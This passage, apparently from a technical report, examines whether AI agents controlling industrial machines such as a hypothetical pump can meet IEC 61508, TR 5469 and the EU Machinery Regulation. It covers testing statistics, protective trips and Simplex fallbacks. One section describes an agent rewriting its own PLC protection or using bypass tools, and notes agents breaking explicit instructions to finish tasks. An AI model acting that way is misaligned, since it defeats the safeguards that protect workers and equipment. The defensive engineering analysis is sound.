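The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose the pump agent's model gives "90" a score of 2 and "70" a score of 1, and no other token is plausible. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "90" about 73 percent of the time. At 0.2, it picks "90" about 99 percent of the time. At zero, it always picks the token with the highest score.

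Even at temperature zero, a hosted model's output may vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and if it adds another 0.4, it still gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A provider's computers process requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the sums. When two tokens have almost the same score, the tiny difference can reverse their ranking, and all the text after that point may differ. The pump's agent could then write "90" or "70" depending on how busy the provider is.

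Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. They then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, which made all 1,000 answers identical but slowed the model.

Repeatable output lets an investigator reproduce a bad command and lets a tester know that an update caused a changed answer. But it doesn't make the answer right. If a model reverses the sign of a speed change, it will repeat that error every time it receives the exact same prompt.

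It also applies only to identical inputs, which an agent in a plant rarely gets. The time changes, and a flow reading of 71.3 becomes 71.4. TR 5469 warns that noise already present in a sensor's signal can sometimes shift a model's output substantially. Engineers therefore need to know how the model behaves across a range of similar inputs, most of which nobody has tested.

Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer has the same weakness, because it corrects occasional errors but makes frequent ones more likely. If random sampling makes the model wrong 10 percent of the time on one input, a majority of five independent answers is wrong only about 0.9 percent of the time. If the model is wrong 90 percent of the time on another input, the majority is wrong about 99.1 percent of the time.

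### How much testing would be enough?

If engineers can't verify a model by reading it, they could treat it as a sealed box and test it until they trust it. Suppose its true probability of failure is p per demand. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true probability is no higher than p, the testers need that chance to be at most 5 percent:

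(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, this gives the 3,000 failure-free tests in the earlier example. The same reasoning works for continuous operation, with hours in place of demands. To support a rate of one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, the model would have to run for about 30 million hours (roughly 3,400 years) without a dangerous failure.

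| Weakest figure that meets the level | Low demand: failure-free demands | Continuous: failure-free operation |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million hours (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300 million hours (34,000 years) |

The low-demand column looks manageable, because a good simulator could present 3,000 emergencies in a few days. A single plant could not reach the figures in the continuous column, which is the relevant one for an agent if people's safety depends on its steady control of a machine.

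If the model fails once during testing, the testers would need about 4,740 demands in total, instead of 3,000, to support the same failure probability of 1 in 1,000. If they then correct the model, they should start counting again, because the corrected model is a new one.

A test without errors may prove little about the true error rate. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a program that watches a car's pedestrian detector and raises an alarm when the detector becomes unreliable. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary driving scenarios, but their 95 percent interval for the true false-alarm rate runs from 0 to 3.6 percent. (The 3/p rule gives 3 percent because it puts all the uncertainty at the upper end.) Similarly, 100 safety demands without a failure would support SIL 1 but not SIL 2.

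The calculation also depends on three assumptions, and an AI agent strains all of them.

The tests must represent real use. In Yang and Wang's simulations, the pedestrian detector worked reliably in 99 percent of ordinary scenarios but failed the safety requirement in 31 of 100 difficult ones, which had rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. If 1 percent of real driving were that difficult, the detector would fail in about 1.3 percent of cases, and if 20 percent were, in about 7 percent. Similarly, testing the pump's agent with every valve open would provide almost no evidence of how it would behave on maintenance days.

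The tests must also be independent. Wording each of 100 plant situations in 30 ways produces 3,000 prompts, but they may reveal little more than 100 tests would. If the model always gives the same output for the same prompt, repeating a prompt adds no information.

Finally, the model must stay the same. If the provider replaces it, the testers have no statistical basis for combining demands on the old model with demands on the new one, unless they can show that the change didn't affect the relevant behaviour. Nobody has a dependable way to show that for a large trained model.

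Testing alone wouldn't satisfy IEC 61508. The standard lists probabilistic testing as one of many techniques, alongside traceable requirements, design reviews and analysis of possible failures. TR 5469 describes such testing as suitable for AI, provided the testers define the target probability and choose the test set systematically.

### What the standards say about AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of techniques for designing software architecture. The entry concerns AI that forecasts or corrects faults in a running system, and it dates from years before modern language models. Engineers often read it more broadly, as advice against AI above SIL 1. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, summarises the edition as neutral on AI at SIL 1 and rating it "not recommended" at any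 higher level.

A developer may still use a technique rated "not recommended", but has to explain why and agree the reasons with the assessor. An assessor who is wary of AI in a pump trip would find better grounds in the rest of the software requirements than in this one line, because they assume that somebody can specify and check what the program does.

TR 5469 offers a more useful framework. It sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can show that it is safe:

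- Class I: existing functional safety standards are enough.
- Class II: existing standards cover part of the work, and known additional methods can cover the rest.
- Class III: no known set of methods is enough.

One product can contain components from more than one class. The ordinary code libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III.

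The report also grades how the AI is used. The pump examples below are hypothetical.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the pump |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, where it can make automatic decisions | Decides when to trip the pump |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, without automatic decisions | Checks whether the flow sensor is drifting |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | Drafts the code for the trip |
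| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Sends speeds that make the trip act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Writes reports from a copy of the plant's data |

The agent in the pump case would be at level C if the plant had a low-flow trip. TR 5469 identifies no adequate methods for class III technology at any level from A1 to C, so giving the model no safety job does not by itself solve the standards problem. The existing standards apply regardless of class only at level D, which requires enough separation and control of the AI's behaviour. Engineers who want to use a language model therefore have a strong reason to put independent protective layers between it and the machine.

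TR 5469 is guidance and contains no requirements that a product could pass or fail. ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, whose first part covers requirements. They registered that part as a project in May 2024. The third part, which will give examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. BSI, the British standards body, says the specification's scope includes AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI that helps engineers design or verify safety functions.

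The 61508 Association, a UK industry group, expects the third edition of IEC 61508 to be published in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026, and the scope now includes a clarification on AI (IEC, 2026). Until the new edition is published, companies have to work with the 2010 text.

In the February 2025 draft, the standard applied unchanged to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It provided no way to certify class III software, although the computer hardware running it could still have a SIL. If the final text keeps these rules, the new edition will make some AI easier to certify, but not the hardest cases.

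### Learned components that could qualify

The best candidates for certification are models that engineers can understand completely after training. Suppose a company uses machine learning to find the minimum safe flow for each pump speed, and the result is a straight line with two coefficients. An engineer can compare the line with the pump maker's data, check it at every permitted speed and write it into a conventional program, so it no longer matters that a learning algorithm found the coefficients. TR 5469 allows this approach and would treat such a model as class I.

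Small neural networks are harder to verify, but it is sometimes possible. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues studied networks for an experimental system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had only five inputs and 300 neurons. They proved that certain unsafe outputs couldn't occur for any input within entire ranges, which ordinary testing could not have established. A similar approach could be realistic for a pump, which might need only five inputs: speed, flow, pressure, temperature and valve position.

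Certified software for AI also exists. TR 5469 cites TensorRT, an NVIDIA product that converts a trained model into a program that can run it, and describes it as certified. The certificate covers the software around the model, so a model that has been converted correctly can still give wrong answers.

A language model could contribute most safely at the development stage. It could draft the code for the pump's low-flow trip, and engineers could then review, test and verify that code as they would any other. The trip would be deterministic and would never call the model. Berard and Kreckel's compiler accepts improvements from tools that nobody has proved correct, provided that a proven checker validates each result. They don't use AI, but the same arrangement would work with a language model as the untrusted tool. The checker would still need a correct specification.

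### Why a large language model doesn't qualify

A language model that decided when to trip the pump would be at usage level A1 and, on present evidence, in class III. It has billions of parameters that nobody can trace to requirements, and it accepts almost any text as input. The proof techniques that work for a network with 300 neurons and five numeric inputs don't scale to such a model. CISA's advice to keep language models out of safety decisions is consistent with this.

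Speed is another difficulty. The standard's design techniques include a guaranteed maximum response time, and TR 5469 considers these techniques applicable to AI as well. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulations, the fastest average decision from a hosted model took 8 seconds, which is too slow for a trip that has to stop the motor within five. A smaller model on local hardware might answer in time, but the developer would still have to guarantee its maximum response time.

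Supporters of AI control reasonably reply that plants already rely every day on control-room workers whose judgement nobody has certified. If an agent makes fewer mistakes than a tired night-shift worker, refusing to use it could make the plant less safe. Alhazmi's simulations provide some support for this argument.

But outperforming a worker doesn't qualify an agent to replace an automatic trip. Engineers fit trips because they don't trust workers to respond correctly every time, and they rarely assume that a person will fail less than once in ten demands. An agent that outperforms a worker may be suited to take over adjusting speeds, but to replace the trip it would have to outperform a sensor, a simple comparison and a switch, which are cheap, fast and easy to check.

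The classification of language models could change, because class III depends on the methods available and TR 5469 describes those available in 2024. Better tools for understanding how models work internally might move some language models into class II. Higher test scores alone wouldn't, because a model that never failed in 3,000 trials could still fail in situations nobody thought to test.

### What happens to a certificate when the model changes

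Under IEC 61508, a company that modifies safety software has to assess the effects of the change, verify what it altered and, depending on those effects, revalidate the whole system. The current software part of the standard lists requirements for organisations that make such modifications (IEC, 2010). The third edition adds requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests to check whether a change has broken something that used to work (IEC, 2026).

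In conventional software, engineers can often confine a change to one module. If they change a pump's low-flow limit, for example, they can make a good case that the emergency stop still works. Retraining a neural network can change any part of its behaviour, so it is safest to assume that every update affects all of it.

Suppose a provider updates its model every three months. At three minutes per simulated emergency, 3,000 new tests would take 150 hours on one simulator, which is inconvenient but possible. Testing to the continuous SIL 3 figure would take 3,000 hours, or 125 days, even with 10,000 copies of the plant running in parallel, so the next version would arrive before the tests finished.

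A company can avoid this by freezing the model. It could run a fixed version on its own hardware and also freeze the software that performs the calculations, because a new version of that software can change the rounding. But known faults then stay in place until the company is ready to test again. TR 5469 recommends planning for model changes from the start, with a protocol that defines which events lead to one and what has to happen then.

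A plant can change even when the model is frozen. A replacement flow sensor may have a slightly different bias, and a faster pump may need a larger safety margin than the one the model learned. In *ARC-2*, a preprint from the company Wybe Labs, Eide and Holt (2026) propose treating changes in an autonomous robot's behaviour separately from changes in its surroundings. If the robot's behaviour drifts from what the certifier tested, the owner restricts what it may do. If its surroundings drift, the owner has to recertify it or redefine where it may work, because the original tests no longer describe those surroundings. Eide and Holt offer no trial of the scheme, and they admit that the total drift can't be measured directly and has to be inferred from several indirect signs. For the pump, the plant's operator could start with a simpler rule that anyone changing a sensor, a valve or a model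 version must first ask which test results the change would make obsolete.

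## Can a certified protective layer make an uncertified model acceptable?

When engineers can't certify a component, they usually put a simpler, certifiable one between it and the equipment it could damage. For the pump, this could be the low-flow trip, which stops the motor whatever speed the agent has requested. This approach works well when the damage has a measurable warning sign and the machine has a safe state. It works much less well against gradual wear or on a machine that can't safely stop.

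### Interlocks, trips and command checkers

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes interlocks from trips in its guidance on control systems. An interlock acts before a command takes effect, and it releases by itself once conditions are safe. A trip acts when a measurement passes a safe limit, and somebody normally has to reset it. The pump needs both. An interlock would block a command to run at 90 percent speed while the valve is shut. But if a worker shut the valve an hour after the agent had raised the speed, there would be no new command to block, and only a trip could protect the pump.

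HSE advises plants to detect a failure as directly as possible, for example by measuring the flow of cooling water instead of checking whether its pump has stopped. A flow sensor on the hypothetical pump would detect a blocked pipe as well as a shut valve. HSE also recommends that a trip signal act directly on the final contactor, because programmable drives can fail in ways that are hard to predict. That advice suits the hypothetical pump because its drive also receives speed commands from the agent.

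A command checker is software that compares each proposed command with fixed rules and live readings before passing it on. The safety layer in Joo and Kim's trial was a command checker that limited the agent's changes, checked whether a person had recently changed the plant's settings, and read back each value it wrote.

A checker for the pump would also need the valve's position because, as Taukoor and colleagues showed, 90 percent speed can be safe or dangerous depending on the valve. It should read the position from the plant, not from the agent's report. Such checkers are mostly research software so far. *ADMITBench* (2026), for instance, has an independent program judge a language model's industrial advice and report the first test the advice fails, but it is a benchmark, not a certified protective layer.

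### A simple controller behind a complex one

When a plant's AI goes wrong, refusing its command or shutting down the plant is sometimes not enough. In the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha published in 2001, a simple controller that engineers have verified can take over from a complex one that they can't verify.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains this kind of protective layer using the example of sorting a list. A fast sorting program may contain errors, so a verified program prevents it from altering any items and checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slower program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list instead, so the final list is always right, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

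A machine is harder to check than a list, because often nobody can tell whether a command is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the command, which is easier. It rejects any command that might prevent recovery and allows the rest. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a second one based on the older 747's. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the second one could handle.

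For the pump, the simple controller could just switch off the motor. If the water is at temperature T and warms by r degrees a second, and the controller needs t seconds to stop the motor, it must act while:

T + r × t ≤ the highest safe temperature

With 50 kilowatts going into 50 kilograms of water, the water warms at a rate r of about 0.24 °C a second. If the limit is 80 °C and stopping takes five seconds, the controller has to act by the time the water reaches 78.8 °C, regardless of how the agent chose its speed.

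*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also builds on Simplex, because engineers can't fully verify realistic systems that contain learned components. But *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats the use of Simplex with language-model agents as an open question, because these agents fail by reasoning badly and ignoring protocols rather than through broken hardware. The question matters more when an agent also orders parts and schedules maintenance than when it only runs a pump. A pump monitor needs only a few readings, but nobody has defined the "recoverable states" of a maintenance schedule.

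A monitor also misses failures its rules don't cover. The program Yang and Wang used to monitor a car's pedestrian detector caught 29 of the detector's 31 failures in difficult simulated scenarios. In the other two, the detector labelled a pedestrian with high confidence as another object, such as a statue, and no rule covered that mistake.

### How much protection does the agent need?

Suppose an agent issues 200 commands a day, and 1 in 100,000 would damage equipment if nothing stopped it. The expected number of damaging commands is:

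200 × 365 ÷ 100,000 = 0.73 a year

Suppose the owner will tolerate 0.005 equipment losses a year, or one in 200 years. The protection then has to cut the risk by a factor of:

0.73 ÷ 0.005 = 146

It may therefore fail at most once in 146 demands, which is within the SIL 2 range. At 1.15 million euros per accident, the average loss would fall from about 840,000 euros a year to 5,750.

If the agent issues 500 commands a day, it sends about 1.8 damaging ones a year. That is more than one demand a year, so the table for high-demand functions applies. The calculation now assumes that every dangerous failure of the protection leads to a loss. The tolerable failure rate is 0.005 ÷ 8,760 hours, or about 0.57 per million hours.

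| | 200 commands a day | 500 commands a day |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging commands a year | 0.73 | 1.83 |
| Mode | Low demand | High demand |
| Most the protection may fail | Once in 146 demands | 0.57 times per million hours |
| Level required | SIL 2 | SIL 2 |
| The low-flow trip described earlier | Passes, with one failure in 150 demands | Falls short, with about 1.5 failures per million hours |

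The required level is SIL 2 in both columns, but the same trip passes in one and falls short in the other.

The 1 in 100,000 figure is the least certain number here. To support it with 95 percent confidence, the plant would have to run about 300,000 commands without a damaging one, which would take over four years at 200 commands a day.

A cautious owner can avoid relying on that number by designing for high demand from the start. If the trip can stop every kind of damaging command, and frequent trips don't wear out the contactor, the plant can't lose pumps more often than the trip fails, however bad the agent is. The best argument for a protective layer is that the owner no longer has to know how often the model makes mistakes, although a bad agent would still keep stopping production.

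The condition that the trip can stop every kind of damaging command is hard to meet. If 5 percent of damaging commands caused harm that the trip couldn't detect, an agent issuing 200 commands a day would cause 0.037 losses a year even if the trip never failed, about seven times the owner's limit. To stay within that limit, a trip that never failed would still have to detect the harm from at least 99.3 percent of damaging commands.

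### What the ordinary control system can contribute

A plant might hope to get the 146-fold reduction by programming more checks into its PLC. IEC 61511, which applies the approach of IEC 61508 to process plants, limits how much protection a plant may claim from its ordinary control system. Ed Marszal, a member of the standards committee, explains the limits in Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*:

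- A protection layer in the ordinary control system can claim a risk reduction of at most 10.
- If a failure of that system caused the dangerous situation, the plant may count only one such layer.
- If something else caused it, the plant may count two.

Two layers in the same system must also be independent enough to justify the risk reduction claimed for them. Marszal recommends giving each layer its own sensors, input cards, output cards and final devices, and would let them share only the central processor. By his analysis, two such layers can together reduce risk by a factor of 100 but not 1,000. A backup controller on standby doesn't count as independent, because it shares parts with the main one and takes over only if the system detects the fault.

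Marszal's example is a fired heater, in which a burner heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system might have caused the low flow, and it might also sound an alarm and turn the burner down to a minimum flame. When the cause and both protections are in the same system, the plant can take credit for only one of the protections.

The pump's owner would have to decide whether a bad command from the agent counts as a control system failure. The cautious answer is yes, because the agent does part of that system's job and its commands pass through the PLC. The plant could then credit an interlock in the PLC with reducing the risk by a factor of 10. A separate trip would have to provide the remaining factor of 14.6, which is in the range for SIL 1. The plant couldn't also take credit for a worker's approval on the control-room screen,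 because the screen belongs to the same control system.

HSE's guidance also limits how reliable an integrator can claim its agent is. Nobody may assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once per 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. A company that needs a lower failure rate to show that the risk is tolerable has to treat the system as safety-related.

At 200 commands a day, the limit corresponds to one damaging command in about 830,000. The owner of an agent with that record would still need a 17.5-fold reduction. Excellent test results can therefore reduce the protection the plant needs, but they can't remove the need for it unless the agent itself qualifies as a safety system, which a language model currently can't do.

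### Damage that a certified trip may allow

A certified trip may not be designed to limit the owner's loss. Marszal describes protection layers as keeping hazards from workers, neighbours and the environment. In his heater example, a burst tube could kill people if it held toxic gas at high pressure, but would cause only "a little bit of equipment damage" if it held water. A plant that rates its trips by the danger to people might fit a SIL 3 trip to the heater carrying gas and almost nothing to the one carrying water.

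Some protective functions allow damage to the machine to prevent a greater loss. Engineers normally design a fire pump to keep running during a fire, even if it destroys itself, because the building matters more. An owner who wants to protect equipment therefore needs to know which loss each function is meant to prevent.

Gradual wear poses a different problem because it can happen without any reading crossing a limit. Joo and Kim's checker limits hourly and cumulative changes to a setting, which would stop an agent from raising a speed in many small steps. But it doesn't limit how long the machine runs at the new setting, so an agent could make one permitted increase and wear out a bearing over the following year.

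A plant could limit the wear itself. Since a ball bearing's life falls with the cube of its load, the controller could keep a running total of:

(load ÷ rated load)³ × hours

Suppose the owner allows the equivalent of 720 hours at rated load each month. At 20 percent above rated load, each hour counts as 1.73 hours, so the agent would use up the month's allowance after about 417 hours, or 17 days. The controller would then hold the agent to a lower speed. This is a sensible control function, but it needs a good estimate of the load, and no plant can buy it as a standard certified trip.

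### When stopping is dangerous

Most trips remove power, but HSE notes that some chemical reactions need cooling and stirring throughout, so losing either can cause a runaway reaction. Other safety functions need power to act. Kenexis gives the example of a valve that releases pressure from a hydrocracker, a high-pressure oil refinery unit. For this reason, Marszal considers the term "fail safe" nearly meaningless and prefers to specify whether a function acts by switching power on or off.

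A walking robot is an extreme case, because it falls over without power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap". Existing machinery standards assume that a machine without power is safe, but a humanoid is safe only while its software keeps it balanced.

The Siemens team put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres, where it carried a small cube between two points along a conveyor. They fitted an emergency stop and a light curtain across the open side, which detects anyone who crosses it. Both connected to a safety PLC, which sent stop commands over a wireless safety protocol. Software on the robot received the commands and triggered the walking controller to bring the robot to a balanced halt.

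The researchers used established methods to find out how much of this chain they could certify. For comparison, they took a conventional Siemens emergency stop that cuts the power with two contactors. The whole function has about 12 dangerous failures per billion hours, which meets SIL 3. The humanoid has a similar chain up to the PLC, but its walking controller takes the place of the contactors. Nobody has a failure rate for that controller, and the computer on the robot isn't safety-rated either. The researchers therefore don't claim a certified level for the complete robot.

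The team tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the PLC. They interrupted the connection in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point, three times each. The robot came to a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a robot that fell in 22 percent of such stops would still have a 5 percent chance of getting through 12 in a row without falling. The team left measurements of stopping distance and the false-alarm rate to a later study.

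Timing is another weakness. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response at about 1.1 seconds, most of it the robot's stopping time, but the longest times they list for each step, including the full wireless timeout, add up to nearly 1.3 seconds. The robot's stopping time also depends on where it is in its stride, because a robot with one foot in the air generally has to put that foot down before it can stop. Stopping too abruptly can also cause a fall.

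If the humanoid falls, it could break itself, whatever it is carrying and the machine beside it. A certified light curtain and PLC can ensure that the stop command is sent, but the outcome still depends on an uncertified controller. In terms of the Simplex architecture, the robot has no simple fallback. Eide and Holt distinguish between withdrawing an autonomous system's authority and physically stopping it. A plant could immediately withdraw the humanoid's authority to continue its task but let it finish its step.

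### When the agent can change its own protection

Sha's design depends on the complex component being unable to corrupt the simple one. An interlock in the pump's PLC wouldn't meet that condition if the agent could rewrite the PLC's program. It would also fail if the agent could overwrite the stored valve position, even by mistake, because the interlock would then allow 90 percent based on a false reading.

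Maintenance tools create the same risk. Workers sometimes need to bypass a trip, for example to test a sensor, and IEC 61511 lists bypass and engineering tools among the things two protection layers may share. An agent with an engineer's credential might be able to use these tools. Telling it not to is a weak safeguard, because agents have already broken explicit instructions in order to finish a software task.

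The low-flow trip should therefore have its own sensor, its own controller and a direct connection to the contactor, with no path for the agent to write to any of them. The agent can still receive a copy of the trip's readings. HSE also expects plants to prevent unauthorised changes to protective systems, and a plant that connects an agent should test this by attempting such a change with the agent's credential.

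### Who has to specify the layer?

The plant operator should decide which losses the protection has to prevent and how often each is tolerable, because it owns the pump and knows what a stopped plant costs. To do this, it needs the integrator to explain which settings the agent can change and how often it will act, and the pump's manufacturer to provide the minimum safe flow. CISA expects operators to add the AI system's possible failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to their existing safety procedures. The contract should name the company that writes the specification and the one that installs and tests the trip.

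The absence of such a layer is usually better evidence of carelessness than the agent's bad command, because anyone who connects a language model to a machine should expect some bad commands. In the pump case, the danger was easy to detect, stopping the motor was safe, and the protection was cheap.

Which company was careless depends on why the layer was missing. If the integrator proposed a trip and the operator refused to pay for it, the operator is mostly to blame. If the operator asked the integrator to find the hazards and the integrator overlooked shut valves, the integrator is more at fault. If neither company examined the hazards, both skipped a step that engineers consider basic. The model developer could rarely have installed a trip at a plant it had never seen.

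The inference is weaker where no suitable protective layer exists. A court would probably not blame an integrator for not buying a certified stop for a humanoid robot if nobody sells one. It could still ask why the companies let the robot work beside an expensive machine, or why they let an agent run a bearing above its rated load for a year without anyone checking the wear.

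## What does the EU Machinery Regulation require of machines that use AI?

From January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will require manufacturers to protect a machine's control software and to limit and record what it does, mainly to prevent injuries. A machine must meet the regulation's conditions before a company sells it or puts it into service. Some AI also needs an independent assessment, but only if it performs a safety function. The agent that wrecked the pump only adjusted speeds, which is not a safety function, so it would not have needed this assessment.

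### When the Regulation applies

The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. Machines already on the market under the directive before that date can stay on sale.

In September 2025, four associations of equipment makers published a *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions*. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, they wanted at least 24 more months for the Regulation's AI provisions because the meaning of those provisions was still unsettled. In their updated paper of March 2026, they dropped that request without giving a reason and asked only to postpone the cybersecurity rules to 11 December 2027. In April, the European Commission foresaw no delay, according to the minutes of its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). An amendment in July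 changed three articles of the Regulation but not its starting date.

### People first, property "where appropriate"

Article 1 aims at a high level of protection for people and, "where appropriate", for domestic animals and property. The detailed requirements in Annex III give property much less weight. Annex III defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, and also defines risk in terms of injury. Most of its requirements apply only where the corresponding hazard exists.

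A pump manufacturer must therefore address the risk that a casing could burst next to a worker. If all that could happen is that a bearing seizes in an empty room, there is no hazard in this sense, although the owner might lose the same 1.15 million euros.

Property matters more in enforcement. If a machine breaks the rules and endangers property, the manufacturer may have to inform the authorities. An EU member state can also order corrective measures for a machine that meets every requirement but still puts property at risk. These powers might prevent further damage, but they don't compensate anyone for damage already done.

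### What the manufacturer has to do

A pump with its motor is a machine under the Regulation. The manufacturer is the company that makes the machine and sells it under its own name, or makes it for its own use. A plant operator that buys a bare pump and fits a motor to it may therefore be the manufacturer of the complete machine.

The manufacturer must first assess the risks from the machine's intended use, reasonably foreseeable misuse, and any software updates it foresees when it sells the machine. It must design out hazards where it can, then add protective measures, and then warn users about any remaining risk. The manufacturer then prepares the technical documentation, carries out a conformity assessment, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. It must keep the documents for at least ten years, and authorities can ask for source code if they need it to check compliance.

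Annex I determines whether the manufacturer can do the conformity assessment alone:

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Not listed in Annex I, such as an ordinary pump | The manufacturer |
| Listed in Part B, such as logic units that ensure safety functions | The manufacturer, if it applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Listed in Part A | Always a notified body |

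Harmonised standards are European standards listed by the Commission in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. An ordinary pump can therefore carry the CE marking because its manufacturer has concluded that it meets the requirements, without an outside check.

### The two AI categories

Two of the six categories in Part A concern AI. The first covers separately sold safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety ...". The second covers machinery with such systems built in, if those systems have not been sold separately.

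In the second category, the notified body examines only the built-in system, not the whole machine, as the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) confirm. If a machine contains an AI safety component that has already passed its own assessment, the machine doesn't need another assessment just because of that component.

According to the recitals, these systems need an outside assessor because their opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data might make harm more likely and more severe.

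A camera system that recognises a worker near a rotating shaft and stops the motor clearly performs a safety function. A machine-learning system that shuts down a pump only to protect the pump probably doesn't, because the definition of a safety component refers to the safety of persons. The owner of an unmanned pump room could install such a system without involving a notified body, even if the system was unreliable.

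### What does "self-evolving" mean?

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". This affects most industrial AI, because engineers usually train a model and freeze it before installing it. A frozen model isn't self-evolving if the term covers only systems that change after sale, but it is if the term also covers systems whose behaviour evolved during training.

The testing company Intertek (2025) supports the wide reading. It argues that the risk comes from the nature of learned systems, not from when they stop learning. For example, a frozen neural network that monitors a machine for anomalies still responds to patterns that nobody programmed. On this view, the two categories cover pre-trained networks, systems built on foundation models, and models trained by trial and error and then frozen. Intertek sells AI assurance services, so it would gain from this reading, and it relies partly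 on "expert interpretations" that it doesn't identify.

The wording favours the narrow reading. The regulation describes machinery that "can learn to perform new actions", and it requires manufacturers to assess risks from behaviour that is intended to evolve during the product's lifecycle. A frozen model's behaviour does not evolve in this way. The recitals also exempt software "incapable of learning or evolving" from the third-party assessment.

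The reasons behind the rule favour the wide reading, because a model remains just as opaque and dependent on its training data after engineers freeze it. The exemption also requires the software to be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A neural network fits that description poorly, unlike a conventional PLC program.

The narrow reading seems better, because "self" suggests that the system changes without an engineer retraining it, and engineers run the training. But a manufacturer that relies on this reading takes a real risk, since the EU's Court of Justice could reject it after the machines are in use.

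The European Commission is still preparing its official guide to the Regulation, which is late. The Commission's machinery expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, but none of them settles this question. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the group writing the draft on AI safety functions had not yet fully approved it in October. The Commission told the expert group that the official guide will not be binding.

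For some products, the answer makes little difference. Part B lists devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions. Manufacturers can assess these products themselves only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, reported in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that there were no harmonised standards on AI under the Regulation in August. A frozen model in a safety controller would therefore probably need assessment by a notified body on either reading. The dispute matters most for safety software outside the Part B categories.

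A language-model agent can change even while its model stays the same. If it keeps notes on how the plant responded and uses them later, it may be "partially" self-evolving even on the narrow reading. The agent also changes when the model developer replaces the hosted model, but that looks more like an ordinary software update than a system evolving by itself.

Autonomy differs from self-evolving behaviour, since an agent can run a pump all night without supervision and without learning anything. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) lists both among the Regulation's new subjects.

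### Limits, protection and records

Several of the control system requirements in Annex III are relevant to AI. Some apply to every machine, and others apply only to machines with self-evolving behaviour, whether or not that behaviour relates to a safety function.

| Requirement | Which machines | What it could mean for a new pump |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting another device, even remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation | All | An agent's commands must not be able to burst the casing near a worker |
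| Software and data critical for compliance need protection against accidental or deliberate corruption | All | An agent can't overwrite the limit at which a safety trip acts |
| The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration | All | New controller code leaves a trace |
| A log must record interventions and the versions of safety software, for five years after each upload | All | An investigator can tell which version of the trip was running |
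| The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space | Self-evolving | An agent that learns can't take over a second pump by itself |
| Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, for one year | Self-evolving | A learned trip records why it didn't act |
| Somebody must be able to correct the machine at all times | Self-evolving | Staff can override what the agent has learned |

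Annex III also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its users may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during any learning phase. A learning system may therefore adjust itself only within the manufacturer's limits.

The requirement on connected devices could matter most for a case like the pump's. The pump maker must consider outside commands at the design stage, at least where people could be hurt. A company that sells a remotely controllable pump in 2027 should ask what happens if a bad command arrives while the valve is closed. If the casing could burst, the company has a good reason to build in low-flow protection.

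Manufacturers don't yet have everything they need to comply. The main standard on protection against corruption, EN 50742, was still a draft in April, with publication planned for October 2026. The Commission's guide now has an endorsed chapter on protection against corruption and parts of the control system rules. IBF Solutions reports that manufacturers' associations estimate the cybersecurity requirements cost more than one million euros for each platform architecture.

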